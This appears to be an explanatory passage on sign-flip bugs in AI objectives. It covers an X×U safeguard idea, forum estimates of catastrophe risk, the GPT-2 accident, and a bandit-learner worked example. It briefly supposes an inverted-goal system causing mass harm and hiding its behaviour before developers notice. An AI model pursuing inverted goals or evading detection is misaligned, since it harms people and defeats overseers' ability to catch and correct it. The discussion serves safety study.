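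Another participant passed on an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which the system maximises X × U. Here U is the objective, scaled from 0 to 1, and X is some trivial feature of the world that the system can set to 1 or −1. Normally, the system sets X to 1 and makes U as high as possible. If a bug makes it minimise the product instead, it sets X to −1 and still makes U as high as possible. Reversing the sign of U alone also does no harm, because the system can again set X to −1. But the trick fails if the bug swaps good and bad labels, so that U becomes 1 − U. The system would then set X to 1 and make U as low as possible. Flipped signs and swapped labels both invert a learner's preferences, but a safeguard against one may not work against the other.

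### How likely and how noticeable is a sign error?

Participants in the same discussion disagreed widely about the risk. One estimated a chance of less than one in a million that a system trained from scratch on a negated objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed. This person had found that models with a flipped sign usually failed to learn, and expected any developer who saw bad behaviour to turn the system off. Another lowered an initial estimate of about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000, but objected that such an error had already happened at a major AI company. These estimates are personal impressions. The GPT-2 accident shows that a sign error can produce a competent model with the wrong aim, but it can't settle the disagreement, because the people involved could easily discard the model.

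Early detection is most plausible when the sign is wrong from the start, because a system still learning basic skills would behave badly in obvious ways long before it could hide anything. Someone must be watching to notice this, however, and in OpenAI's case the developers were asleep. One participant pointed out that some systems had learned to play games at a superhuman level within hours, so developers could miss the warning during even a short break.

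Others argued that most sign errors wouldn't create a system with perfectly inverted goals. For example, if a bug reversed a bonus for trying new strategies, the system would probably stop exploring and become useless. An inverted objective is also most dangerous when everything else works, including the description of human values. Critics thought this combination very unlikely.

By the end, some participants worried more about errors that occur after training, when the system is already capable. They suggested checksums and error-correcting memory, which can detect or repair accidental changes to stored data. Neither would catch a programmer's sign error, because both would preserve the wrong sign as written.

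How quickly a late error changes a greedy bandit learner's choices depends on where the error occurs. Suppose the learner has played arm A 5,000 times with an average reward of 0.7, and arm B's average is 0.4. If the reports are inverted from then on, A's average falls so slowly that the learner needs about 15,000 more plays to switch to B. If a bug instead makes it choose the arm with the lowest average, it switches in the next round. Someone watching the learner's choices would notice the bug almost immediately but miss the inverted reports for thousands of rounds. Comparing a single new report with the true reward would reveal the inversion immediately, though this check would never detect the bug.
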